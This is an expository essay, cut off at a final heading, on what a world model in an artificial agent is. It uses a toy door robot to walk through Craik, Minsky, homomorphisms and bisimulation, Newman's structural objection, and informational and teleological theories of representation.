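# World models in artificial agents: how internal states correspond to the environment, and what makes a model comprehensive or successful

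## Agents, environments and the idea of an internal model

A world model is whatever inside an agent lets it answer questions about its environment without experimenting in it. The agent may be an animal, a robot or a computer program, and the questions are mainly about what would happen if it took a particular action, such as pushing an object or moving to another place. The idea entered psychology in the 1940s and artificial intelligence soon afterwards. Much of the theory since then concerns whether an agent that reliably achieves its goals must contain such a model, and how much of the world the model has to cover.

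Researchers do not agree on what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists several kinds of system that now go by the name, including predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. It adds that even a bare rule for choosing actions can be seen as containing a model of the world. Sorting out these uses first requires some common vocabulary.

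### The agent, the environment and the door robot

An *agent* is a system that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions that affect it. The *state* of the environment, written s, is a description of everything about the environment at one moment that affects its future behaviour. An *observation*, o, is what the agent's sensors deliver, and it may reveal only part of the state. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, gives the photons that fall on a retina and the pixels in a video frame as examples of observations.

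A toy environment, the door robot, gives each term something definite to refer to. A robot is in room A or room B. The door between the rooms is open or closed. A lamp alternates between red and green at every step, whatever the robot does. Two rooms, two door positions and two colours make eight states, such as (A, closed, red). The robot has three *actions*, written a:

| Action | If the door is open | If the door is closed |
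|---|---|---|
| Move | The robot passes into the other room | The robot stays where it is |
| Push | The door stays open | The door opens with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays closed |
| Pull | The door closes | The door stays closed |

The *transition function*, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. If the robot pushes in (A, closed, red), the next state is (A, open, green) with probability 0.8 and (A, closed, green) with probability 0.2. Eight states and three actions make 24 state-action pairs, each with a probability for each of the eight possible next states, so the complete function is a table of 192 numbers, all but 28 of which are zero. The formula doesn't include the past because a state is defined to include any history that affects what happens next. If the door jammed permanently after three failed pushes, for example, the state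 would have to include the number of failed pushes.

A *policy*, π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action, given its history and any goal it has. In Zhu's notation, the history at time t is hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), everything the agent has observed and done so far, and π(a | hₜ, g) is the probability that it chooses action a given that history and goal g. If the goal is to reach room B and the sensors report the whole state, a good policy for a robot in room A is very short: push if the door is closed, move if it is open. Starting behind a closed door, the robot needs 1.25 pushes on average and reaches room B within three steps with probability 0.96.

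If the sensors report the room and the lamp but not the door, the robot cannot use that policy as it stands, because it cannot tell which half of the rule applies. It can still keep a *belief state*, the probability it should assign to each possible state given its whole history. In the standard calculation, which Zhu sets out, the agent first uses the transition function to predict where its last action has probably led, then uses the new observation to correct that prediction by Bayes' rule. A robot that starts out knowing the door is closed should assign a probability of 0.8 to the door being open after one push, and 0.96 after two. If it then tries to move and finds itself still in room A, the probability drops to zero. An agent that computes its beliefs this way must contain the transition function or an estimate of it. The short policy for the robot that sees everything contains no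 such table, at least not explicitly.

### Craik's small-scale model

The idea that creatures carry something like this inside them is older than the notation. The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed it in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), where he observed that thought can predict events. For example, an engineer can find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building bridges and sending trains over them. Craik divided the process into three stages. The engineer translates the external situation into words, numbers or other symbols, infers further symbols from them, and then translates these back into external events, either by building to the design or by recognising that what happens matches the prediction. The result is much the same as if the physical events had taken place, even though there is no material bridge in the engineer's head.

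Machines can do this too, and Craik's best case is Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a Victorian calculating machine of pulleys and levers. The height of the tide in a harbour is close to a sum of regular oscillations, each with its own frequency and size:

height(t) = average level + A₁cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + …

Each pulley rises and falls at one of these frequencies, and the machine adds their motions together. An operator sets the pulleys to suit the harbour (translation), turns the machine (inference) and reads off the water level for a future hour (retranslation).

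Craik defined a model as something with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, so a machine can model the sea without looking like it. By "relation-structure" he meant that the model is a physical thing that works in the same way as the original "in the aspects under consideration at any moment". Later theorists expressed this idea mathematically as a homomorphism, a mapping that may merge states but preserves how they change. The definition doesn't depend on which of the two things comes first. The designers of the liner *Queen Mary* tested a small hull in a tank, and Craik held that cheapness, speed and convenience were the only reasons to use the small boat as a model of the large one rather than the reverse.

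He acknowledged that every working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere, because it has properties the original lacks or lacks some that the original has. He also warned that a symbol standing for two distinct kinds of thing is liable to mislead. For the door robot, how much this matters depends on the purpose. If a single internal mark stands for both "open" and "closed", the robot will misjudge what "move" does, but using a single mark for both colours of the lamp won't affect its route to room B.

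Craik hypothesized that the nervous system is the same sort of machine as the tide predictor. The sense organs translate events into patterns of neural excitation, these patterns excite others, and the muscles turn the outcome back into events. An organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality and its own possible actions could try out alternatives, pick the best, and react to situations before they arose. Unlike a tide predictor, which cannot change the tide, an animal's model must include what the animal might do, represented by a in P(s′ | s, a).

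Craik offered little physiological support for this account and called the evidence "scanty". He argued that models are useful and, by analogy with calculating machines, that modelling is one way of predicting that we know works and that the nervous system has the means to do it. He allowed that the mind might also work in other ways. So he explained what an internal model would be good for, but left open whether a creature could do as well without one. The robot that pushes at closed doors and walks through open ones reaches room B without trying out alternatives internally.

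### Minsky's observer

Craik's definition requires a model to work like the original "in the aspects under consideration", but it does not specify who is considering them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, addresses this in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965) by including an observer in his definition. He starts from knowledge. If a creature can answer a question about a hypothetical experiment without performing the experiment, it has shown that it knows something about the world. He then defines an object A* as a model of an object A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer questions that interest B about A. When A is the world, these questions are experiments, and A* is a good model if its answers to the questions important to B mostly agree with the results the experiments would give.

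Minsky called the relation "inherently ternary", meaning that it always involves A, A* and B. Without B, one would have to say which features of A a model must share, and A and A* alone don't determine that. For example, a table of the door robot's world that omits the lamp can be used to answer every question about rooms and doors correctly, but no question about colours. Whether it is a good model depends on what someone wants to know. The definition also makes modelling a matter of degree, so two people with different interests may rank the same two models in opposite orders without either being wrong.

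The drawback is that a sufficiently clever user, B, can extract answers from almost anything, and then the credit belongs to B. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell reports a remedy from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. Anyone who attributes a model to a system should state both which questions the model helps to answer and how much work the user must do to get the answers. Mitchell also asks what mechanism plays the part of B when the model is inside a head or a machine and there is no obvious separate user. She calls this a scientific conundrum that nobody yet understands well. Minsky handled the internal case by putting the scientist in that role. When a man M answers questions about the world, we, as B, attribute the ability to some mechanism W* inside M.

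Minsky did not expect any intelligent machine to keep all its knowledge in W* and use the rest of M only as general-purpose machinery for coding questions, decoding answers and managing the process. That division would be convenient, but the coding itself requires some knowledge. For example, a door robot with a camera has to turn an image into the word "open" before it can consult any table, so it must know what open doors look like. This is knowledge about the world, but it is outside W*.

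His remarks on computer programs blur the boundary further. A single conditional branch can make nearly the same set of instructions behave like two quite different machines. A skill can also change its form with practice. A beginner at the piano looks up the rules of notation for each note, while an experienced player seems to have built special mechanisms that work without the rules. The door robot's short policy could have arisen in the same way. A designer, or the robot itself, may have worked through the transition table, found that pushing and then moving is best, and stored only that result.

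We can therefore distinguish an *explicit* model, which someone built as a separate and usable component, from an *implicit* one, which an investigator can only recover from an agent's behaviour or internal activity. The location of an explicit model is known. Claims about implicit models are harder to settle, and Minsky's doubt applies fully to them, because failing to find a self-contained W* does not show that the agent lacks the knowledge.

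### Four things that people call a world model

Some researchers use "world model" to mean *a representation of the current state*. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose neural network turns camera images into motor commands. They count the network as having a world model if a simple function can compute the robot's position on a floor plan from the network's intermediate values, even if the network can't simulate the results of actions. They do not infer a model from good performance alone, because a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences, and they see no point in saying that such a program has a model of the game. Experiments that recover a board position or a map from a network's activity look for a world model in this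 sense. Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, also uses the term this way when he cites the record that a video game keeps of its characters, their locations and their belongings, although a programmer built that model deliberately.

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward, and in robotics, a world model is normally a predictor of the results of actions, in effect an estimate of P(s′ | s, a). *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes the standard form as a model that takes the present state or observation and an action, and predicts the next state or a series of future states. The computer scientist Yann LeCun holds strictly to this definition. In *World Models*, a 2026 lecture at Brown University, he defined a world model as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention on a system, in an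 abstract representation that leaves out much of the detail. The recent theorems on whether an agent that achieves many goals must have a world model concern predictors of this kind.

An agent can have a representation of the state without a predictor, or the reverse. The door robot might correctly register that the door is closed but be unable to work out what a push would do. Or it might store all 192 numbers of its transition table but, without a sensor on the door, not know which rows apply. Finding one inside an agent is therefore weak evidence that it has the other.

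The public is most likely to meet the term "world model" as a name for a generator of video or interactive scenes. World Labs calls such systems renderers and counts Google's Genie 3 among them. The user steers, and the model produces the frames a viewer would see. The buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive between them. Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world* describes a simulated shop for training a robot shopkeeper. The video does not show the broken freezer at the back that is spoiling the fish, and when the model generates one aisle, the neighbouring aisles do not exist.

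Claims about video generators are usually about realism, which does not show that a model can predict the results of actions. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a video system may be called a world model because it scores well on a statistical measure of how closely its clips resemble real footage, even if it takes no actions as input. LeCun went further and listed video generators and world simulators among the things world models should not be. That seems too strong as a definition, because the categories overlap. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) separates passive models, which continue a video from what they have seen, from action-conditioned ones, which also receive a series of controls, such as a robot's movements. An action-conditioned video model therefore predicts the results of actions in the form of video. Still,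 a model can succeed at prediction without realism, or the reverse, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) points out in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*. It may capture just the state that a decision depends on but draw it badly, or it may produce striking footage but lose track of whatever is out of view. In the door robot's case, a model with the second fault might show the door swinging open convincingly, then show it shut after the camera turns to the lamp and back.

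World Labs has another category, the planner, which takes an observation and a goal and outputs an action. In the terms used above, this is a policy. It may or may not contain a model, and defining it as a world model would assume an answer to the question of whether successful agents need one.

Finally, in arguments about language models, "world model" often means *general knowledge of the world*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that a network trained to predict the next word of many texts learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world and the people in it (quoted by Mitchell). Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a language model, unlike a reinforcement-learning agent, is not trained by acting on an environment and observing the results. The question is then whether it has internal representations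 that let it produce language consistent with how the world is and how it behaves.

The claim is hard to test in such a broad form. According to Mitchell, Andreas makes it definite by ranking models by the questions they can answer, using the solar system as an example. A look-up table returns only stored answers. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun but not where any planet will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows their relative positions at later times. Only a simulator that includes gravity can help predict how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Evidence that a language model's internal activity encodes the locations of cities would put it on the map's level for geography, but would not show whether it can predict how closing a bridge would affect traffic.

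## Correspondence as shared structure

Craik held that a model must share the "relation-structure" of the thing it models. To make this exact, we have to say which relations must match and how the parts of the two systems pair off. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, the mathematician Newman (1928) defined shared structure for things that do not change. If we draw one dot for each person in a group, and join two dots with a line exactly when those two people know each other, the people and the dots have the same structure. A one-to-one pairing that preserves relations in this way is an *isomorphism*. The matching relations do not need to resemble each other, so acquaintance can correspond to a line of ink.

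### Stepping the world and stepping the model

In a world that changes, the relation to preserve is that a given action leads from one state to another. Suppose first that every action has a single certain result, and write T(s, a) for the state that follows s when the agent takes action a. The model has states of its own, m, and a rule U(m, a) for the model state that comes next. A translation, f, assigns a model state to every state of the world. Leaving rewards aside for the moment, Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, call f a *homomorphism* if, for every state and action,

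f(T(s, a)) = U(f(s), a)

On the left, the world advances one step and we translate the result, while on the right we translate first and then step the model. Both routes must end at the same model state. When they do, Craik's engineer can translate, infer and translate back without error. Checking single steps is enough to guarantee predictions of any length, because each step starts from a correctly translated state. If f also pairs the states one to one, it is an isomorphism. Otherwise it merges some states, and the model is smaller than the world.

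The door robot's push works only some of the time, so the rule needs probabilities. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual version. If Q is the model's transition function, then for every state, action and model state m′,

Q(m′ | f(s), a) = the sum of P(s′ | s, a) over all states s′ with f(s′) = m′

The model's probability of reaching m′ is the total probability of reaching any of the world states that m′ stands for. This total must be the same for all starting states that translate to the same model state, because the model's table has only one entry for that transition.

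Merging states that differ only in the lamp passes this test. A push is equally likely to open the door under either light, so after translation (A, closed, red) and (A, closed, green) both lead to (A, open) with probability 0.8 and (A, closed) with probability 0.2. The other combinations of state and action also agree, so the robot's world has a valid four-state model. Its table holds 48 numbers instead of 192, and only 14 are nonzero.

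The model fails if it merges the open-door and closed-door states. (A, open, red) and (A, closed, red) both become (A, red), but "move" from that state takes the robot to room B with probability 1 if the door was open and 0 if it was closed. Entering 0.5 in the table does not fix this, even if the door is open half the time. The model would then give two failed moves in a row a probability of 0.25, but the true probability is 0.5 because a door that is closed for the first move is still closed for the second.

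The model can leave out the lamp but must keep the door, because the door affects where the robot ends up. Ravindran and Barto's *SMDP Homomorphisms* turns this reasoning into a procedure for worlds whose states consist of separate features. The procedure starts with the features on which the reward depends and works backwards, adding any feature that influences one already on the list. If the robot earns its reward for being in room B, the list begins with the robot's room. The door influences which room the robot is in, so the procedure adds it. The procedure then stops without adding the lamp, because nothing on the list depends on it.

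### Bisimulation

We can also ask which states of the world are interchangeable without referring to a model. Givan, Dean and Greig answered this in 2003 by adapting an idea from the theory of concurrent computer processes, where two processes are equivalent if each can match every move of the other. In the version in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012), two states are *bisimilar* if each action brings the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each class of bisimilar states.

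An algorithm can find the classes without knowing them in advance. It starts with all the states in one block and splits a block only when its states differ in their rewards or in which blocks their actions lead to. Suppose the door robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins in room B, and 0 otherwise. The rewards split the eight states into four A states and four B states. The result of "move" depends on the door, so each block splits again. No further splits are needed, which leaves the four-state model without the lamp. If the robot were rewarded for a green light instead, the algorithm would stop at two blocks, red and green, and the model would contain neither the rooms nor the door. Both models are exact, although they have no variables in common.

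If the model didn't have to preserve reward, all eight states could merge into one, to which every action leads back. This one-state model satisfies the equation for transitions perfectly but is useless. Zhang and colleagues rule it out by requiring merged states to produce the same observation. Under that condition, the robot's model can't leave out even the lamp if the robot's sensors report its colour. A homomorphism therefore guarantees only that the model preserves the dynamics of the distinctions it keeps. Something else has to determine which distinctions to keep.

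Ravindran and Barto also allow the translation to relabel actions, as well as states. Their example is a square grid with a goal in the north-east corner. Two squares that mirror each other across the diagonal through the goal are equally far from it, but the agent should go east from one and north from the other. Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997) gave an earlier method for shrinking such problems, but it could not merge these squares because it compared each action only with itself. If "east" in one square can correspond to "north" in the other, mirrored squares can be merged and the grid shrinks to about half its size. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) describes this approach as a counterpart of bisimulation for state-action pairs.

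When a model is a homomorphic image of the world, an agent can solve the smaller problem instead of the larger one. Ravindran and Barto proved that a policy that is optimal in such a model remains optimal when translated back into the world. An abstraction can also support good planning without being a homomorphism. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) gives a weaker requirement that every homomorphism satisfies, along with examples that satisfy it but correspond to no homomorphism or bisimulation.

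### Measuring how far the condition fails

Exact agreement is fragile because, as Ferns and colleagues point out, the probabilities in a real model are usually estimates, and a tiny change in one of them can stop two states from being bisimilar. If the door opens on 82% of pushes when the lamp is green and 78% when it is red, the four-state model is strictly no longer valid, but it would be odd to say that it no longer models the robot's world.

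Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, handle such cases by averaging over the merged states and measuring the error. Here the average for a push is 0.80. Their measure Kₚ is the largest total difference between the true and the averaged probabilities for any state and action. A push under the green light gives |0.82 − 0.80| + |0.18 − 0.20| = 0.04, and so does a push under the red one. A second measure, Kᵣ, is the largest error in the rewards. They then prove a limit on how much an agent can lose by following the policy that is best in the averaged model:

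loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (Kᵣ + γ/(1 − γ) × δ × Kₚ/2)

The discount factor γ, which must be below 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. δ is the difference between the largest and smallest rewards in the model. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each step in room B, the robot can collect at most 10. The formula limits the loss to at most 3.6. The actual loss is zero, because pushing at a closed door and walking through an open one is still the best policy under either light.

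If we also drop the door and average over open and closed, Kₚ rises to 1 and the limit to 90. That limit guarantees nothing, because the robot can lose at most 10 anyway. In the averaged model, "move" gets the robot out of room A half the time and "push" never does, so the best policy in room A is always to move. The actual loss is therefore large for a robot that starts behind a closed door, since it will walk into the door forever and earn nothing, instead of the roughly 7.9 it could have expected.

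The averages can be weighted. Ravindran and Barto suggest weighting each merged state by how often the agent encounters it, which suits an agent that learns from experience. The numbers in the model then depend partly on the agent's own habits. A robot that has nearly always found the door open will give "move" a high chance of success, and that estimate will be badly wrong when the door is shut.

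Ferns and colleagues instead assign a distance to every pair of states. The distance is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar, and it grows smoothly as their rewards and transition probabilities diverge. To compare the results of an action in two states, they find the smallest average distance that probability must be moved between states to turn one set of transition probabilities into the other. This calculation depends on the distances being defined, so they start with every distance at zero and recalculate until the distances converge. States that are close together are guaranteed to be close in value, meaning the reward an agent can expect from them if it acts as well as possible.

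Finding a good approximate model can be much harder than checking an exact one. *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) gives an efficient algorithm for deciding whether two decision processes are equivalent, but proves that finding the smallest approximately equivalent one is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. A single number also does not always capture how wrong a model is. *World model*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, suggests that some models may only be partially ordered, because their errors cannot be compared. For example, one model might represent a door slightly inaccurately, while another leaves out a lamp.

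Ravindran and Barto acknowledge that, once errors are allowed, an approximate homomorphism exists from any decision process to any other, and that whether one is useful depends only on the size of its errors.

### As many definitions of isomorphism as of model

A homomorphism of decision processes is only one way to define shared structure. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, looked for a general definition of "model" and did not find one. They began with a clear case, a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral in which every length is about a hundredth of the original. A relief model of Switzerland, however, may exaggerate the heights by using different vertical and horizontal scales. A Mercator map distorts distances in a more complicated way. A subway map preserves only the connections between stations, and still more abstract "maps"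 can be described only mathematically.

Conant and Ashby found the same gradation in models that move. An electric current through conducting sheets can accurately reproduce the flow of underground water in Arizona. A model sailing boat does not behave in proportion to a full-sized one, so relating the two takes a more complex rule. They saw no natural boundary between models and other things at any point in either series.

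Isomorphism didn't provide the boundary either, because it has a single meaning for finite groups, where it began, but many when extended to machines. One standard definition translates a machine's states, inputs and outputs separately. A looser one translates each state and input together as a pair, and Ravindran and Barto use some of that freedom when they relabel actions. A third ignores internal states and requires only inputs and outputs to correspond. By that standard, a door robot that consults its transition table is equivalent to one that follows the short policy whenever they behave alike, so the question of whether an agent contains a model can't arise.

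Conant and Ashby concluded that "isomorphism" seems to have as many possible definitions as "model" does. They admitted that adjusting the definitions could make almost any claim true, including the title of their own paper. They then chose one kind of mapping for their theorem about regulators and defended the theorem as worth stating. The strength of any such theorem depends heavily on which mapping is chosen.

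### Newman's objection

Newman had found a deeper problem four decades earlier, when he criticized Bertrand Russell's claim in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. On Russell's view, we can infer that the causes of high and low notes form a series, as the notes themselves do, but not what property orders those causes. Newman compared this kind of knowledge to what a blind man could be told about a picture.

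He objected that such knowledge is almost empty. It amounts to knowing that the world has the structure W under *some* relation R. But any collection with the right number of members has the structure W under some relation. In the logic that Russell used, a relation is the set of pairs, or larger groups, of things that stand in it, so one can produce a relation with a given structure by listing those pairs or groups.

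The argument also applies to the door robot. We can assign each of eight coins in a drawer to a different one of the robot's eight states, then define "push-leads-to" among the coins by copying the transition table, so that one coin push-leads to another with probability 0.8 whenever the table gives that probability for their two states. We can do the same for "move" and "pull". The coins are now isomorphic to the robot's world, and this required only that there be eight of them. An animal's brain or a large neural network has far more than eight internal states. If a world model only needs to have the same structure as the world under some relation or other, then both contain a model of the door robot's world and of every other world that is small enough.

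According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, Demopoulos and Friedman extended the argument to scientific theories in 1985. If we replace every term for something unobservable, such as "electron", with "there is something that", and keep only the relations between these unobservable things, the resulting statement is true as long as the theory is consistent, its observable predictions are correct and the world contains enough objects. Apart from its predictions, the theory would then contain only information about how many things there are.

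### Do real relations solve the problem?

Newman considered the objection that the relation has to be a real one, not just a list of pairs. He called a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, like the relations among the coins. Excluding fictitious relations is not enough, because once the objects have names it is easy to find relations that are real but trivial. If four events are called a, α, β and γ, then "denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a real relation that connects a to each of the others and connects no other pair. Requiring an important relation does not solve the problem either, because under Russell's theory we can know only which things a relation connects, which gives us no basis for ranking relations. Newman concluded that Russell had to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation, which he called "causal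 proximity", and claim knowledge of structure only with respect to that relation. This gives the theory content again but abandons the claim that we know only structure.

Melia and Saatsi (2006) defend structuralism by limiting it to natural or causally significant properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Demopoulos replies that a theory may make significant claims about relations that are not natural, and that its meaning does not depend on a commitment to natural ones. *Ramsey equivalence* (2017) argues that even if structuralists are entitled to the restriction, it fails because it still gives an implausible account of when two theories share a structure.

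World models are an easier case because someone studying a robot can examine both its internals and its environment, whereas Russell was asking about a world he could reach only through his own perceptions. The relation in the environment is the transition function, which the investigator can test by pushing doors. The relation inside the robot is whatever its mechanism does when a signal for "push" arrives. Both relations are fixed before anyone looks for a translation between them. The coins in a drawer therefore no longer qualify as a model, because a signal for "push" has no effect on them.

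The causal requirement also has to cover actions that the robot never takes, because a homomorphism has to hold for every state and every action. A wall clock fails this requirement. It enters a new state every minute, and its mechanism causes each state to follow the one before, so its states can be matched, minute by minute, to any single history of the door robot. But the clock would have gone through the same states if the robot had pulled the door instead of pushing it, so the match doesn't extend to that action.

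The reply works so far, but it doesn't restrict the translation, and recent research on neural networks shows how much that allows. To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's internal activity. They then overwrite that activity and check whether the output changes as the algorithm implies. This tests for the kind of real causal relations the reply requires. Yet *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a complicated enough translation can align any algorithm perfectly with any network. In its experiments, the alignments were nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) concludes that, with no limit on the translation, every network implements every algorithm, as long as the network produces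 the right outputs, is large enough and loses almost no information between layers.

That last condition helps to explain the result. If different inputs always produce different internal activity, that activity preserves all the information about the input, and a powerful translation can compute the algorithm's variables from it. For example, a door robot might store only an encrypted photograph of the room. Some function turns the encrypted file into "open" or "closed", but the decrypting and recognising happen in that function, not in the robot.

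The remedy is to restrict the translation as well as the relations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends linear translations, essentially weighted sums of the network's internal values, when there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, investigators have to weigh a translation's accuracy against its complexity case by case. Li and colleagues, whose definition also requires two routes through a diagram to agree, add the requirement that the supposed world model not be a trivial consequence of the network's data or task. These restrictions make claims of shared structure falsifiable, but nobody has a principled rule for how simple a translation must be, so two investigators who set different limits may disagree about whether the same network has a model of the door.

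## What makes an internal state stand for something in the environment

Suppose two investigators agree on a translation that pairs one of the robot's internal states with the door being open. They still have to explain why that state is *about* the door and what would make it wrong. Shared structure explains neither. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out, resemblance is symmetric, so the liner resembles Craik's model hull just as the hull resembles the liner. Representation is not symmetric, since a thought about a dog represents the dog but the dog does not represent the thought. A resemblance also can't be false, because it either holds or doesn't.

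Philosophers call what a state stands for its *content*. Shea (2018) admits in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that there is no agreed account of what determines content, although psychologists and neuroscientists rely on the notion constantly. Some signs get their content from convention, as a red octagon means "stop" because people decided it would. Nobody assigns meanings to the states that a brain or a trained network develops for itself, so their content must have another source.

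The usual test of a proposed source of content is whether it allows for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The paper is the *target*, the philosopher Robert Cummins's term for the thing a state applies to on a given occasion, and the content is "cat". The person has misrepresented the paper because the content doesn't match the target.

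The door robot has an internal state, D, that comes on when its camera picks up a bright upright rectangle, which is how the lit room beyond looks through an open doorway. When D is on, the robot moves. If the closed door's glossy paint reflects sunlight as a bright upright rectangle, D comes on and the robot drives into the door. D seems clearly wrong in this case, but one could insist that it stands for "an open door or a reflection", which would make it correct.

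### Carrying information

The crudest account is that a state stands for whatever causes it. Open doors and reflections both cause D, so on this account D would stand for either one and could never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, illustrates it with a white wall under a hidden red bulb, which produces the same state in an observer as a red wall in ordinary light. Cummins, in *Covariance II*, notes that the account also leaves out too much, because many cats never cause anyone to think of a cat.

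Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) relied on information instead of causes alone. In Martínez's version, A *indicates* B if B is more probable given A than otherwise. Suppose the door is open on half of the robot's runs, and the reflection appears on a tenth of the other runs and lasts the whole run. D then raises the probability of an open door from 0.5 to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91, so D indicates an open door even on the afternoon when the door is closed. But D also raises the probability of "open door or reflection" from 0.55 to 1. If D stands for whatever it correlates with best, it stands for the disjunction, and its occurrence that afternoon is not an error.

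Dennis Stampe suggested in 1977 that only the causes that operate under normal conditions should count. A tree's rings show its age if no severe drought interrupted its growth, and D would show that the door is open if no sunlight falls on the door. Martínez objects that such conditions seem "plucked out of thin air". If scientists choose them, the theory describes only what the state represents for the scientists. Normal conditions also don't exclude intermediate causes. Even in perfect light, an open door switches D on through a pattern of pixels, so D might stand for the pixels.

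In 1986, Dretske turned to function to explain how a state can misrepresent the environment. In a blog post on the argument, Feser (2010) gives the example of a faulty doorbell that rings when nobody has pressed the button. We still take the ring to mean that somebody has pressed it, because the bell's function is to signal a press. People gave the bell that function, so Dretske looked for natural functions in the needs of organisms.

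His example was a marine bacterium that contains magnetic crystals and swims along the Earth's magnetic field. According to *Magnetic Misfits* (Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, 2006), such bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere typically swim towards geomagnetic north, which also takes them down to the oxygen level they prefer. A bar magnet held nearby can send one the wrong way. If the crystals' function is to indicate the direction of the local field, they are still working correctly, but if it is to indicate where there is less oxygen, they are in error. In the robot's case, the bright rectangle corresponds to the field and the open door to the water with less oxygen.

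Dretske also used learning to fix functions. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that this does not ensure that misrepresentation is possible. Had a reflection occurred during the robot's training, it would also have switched D on, so we can equally say that the robot learned to use an indicator of "open door or reflection". Godfrey-Smith (1992) likewise concludes in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails, though he thinks the failure points towards a better theory. Experiments that recover the door's position from a network's activity have the same problem. They show that the activity carries information about the door, but not what would count as an error.

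### Doing a job

Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) shifted attention from what produces a state to what uses it. On this view, which philosophers call *teleosemantics*, a representation stands between a producer and a consumer. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* gives the example of vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each call is true when the response it triggers would help the monkeys survive, so the calls stand for leopards, eagles and snakes. DeLancey's *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* explains that, by the same reasoning, the bacterium's state means something like "this way leads away from oxygen", because a bacterium has no use for north as such.

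The consumer of D is the part of the robot that starts the wheels. Starting them takes the robot to room B only if the door is open. D therefore stands for an open door, no matter how reliably a shiny closed door switches it on, and it is false on the sunny afternoon.

This verdict depends on a historical notion of function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping, not the noise, helped ancestral animals survive and pass on their hearts. A heart that can no longer pump still has that function. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defends this feature of the theory, which allows for malfunction and therefore for error.

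Training can play the same role as evolution here. Shea's *task functions* are outcomes that a system produces robustly across varied circumstances and that a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised. If rewards for reaching room B strengthened the link between D and the wheels, reaching room B is a task function. The correlation between D and open doors helps explain the robot's success, whereas the correlation with reflections only explains some of its failures.

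History may still leave the content vague. Suppose nobody ever put a box in the doorway during training. "The door is open" and "the way through is clear" then explain the robot's success equally well, and its history doesn't determine whether D is wrong when the door is open but a box blocks the way. Philosophers have long had the same argument about a frog that snaps at passing flies, whose visual state might stand for a fly, for food or for any small, dark, moving thing. Frances Egan argues in *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* that neither informational nor teleological theories yield contents as definite as the ones we assume mental states have. Millikan disagrees with Daniel Dennett, who holds, according to her essay *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, that we can identify the purposes of a design, natural or human, only by interpreting it, so there is always some freedom in the reading.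 For a robot that only needs to get through the doorway, some vagueness about boxes seems harmless.

A more awkward consequence of these theories is that a creature's history affects the content of its present thoughts. Godfrey-Smith (1998) acknowledges this in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, while crediting the theories with a good explanation of error. If a factory fault produced a second robot with exactly the same wiring as the trained one, it would open doors and change rooms just as well. But its D would have no history of selection or training, so it would have no function, would stand for nothing and could not be wrong about the reflection. D might acquire a function once feedback began to shape it, but the robot's behaviour would look the same before and after.

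Mendelovici's *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (2012) raises a problem for the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan. Nothing in the world may have the colours we seem to see, in which case colour experience would misrepresent every tomato in the same way each time. Theories that tie a state's content to what it tracks have difficulty allowing for this, because they tend to imply that colour experience represents whatever surface property it tracks, which would make the experience correct.

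### Using a resemblance

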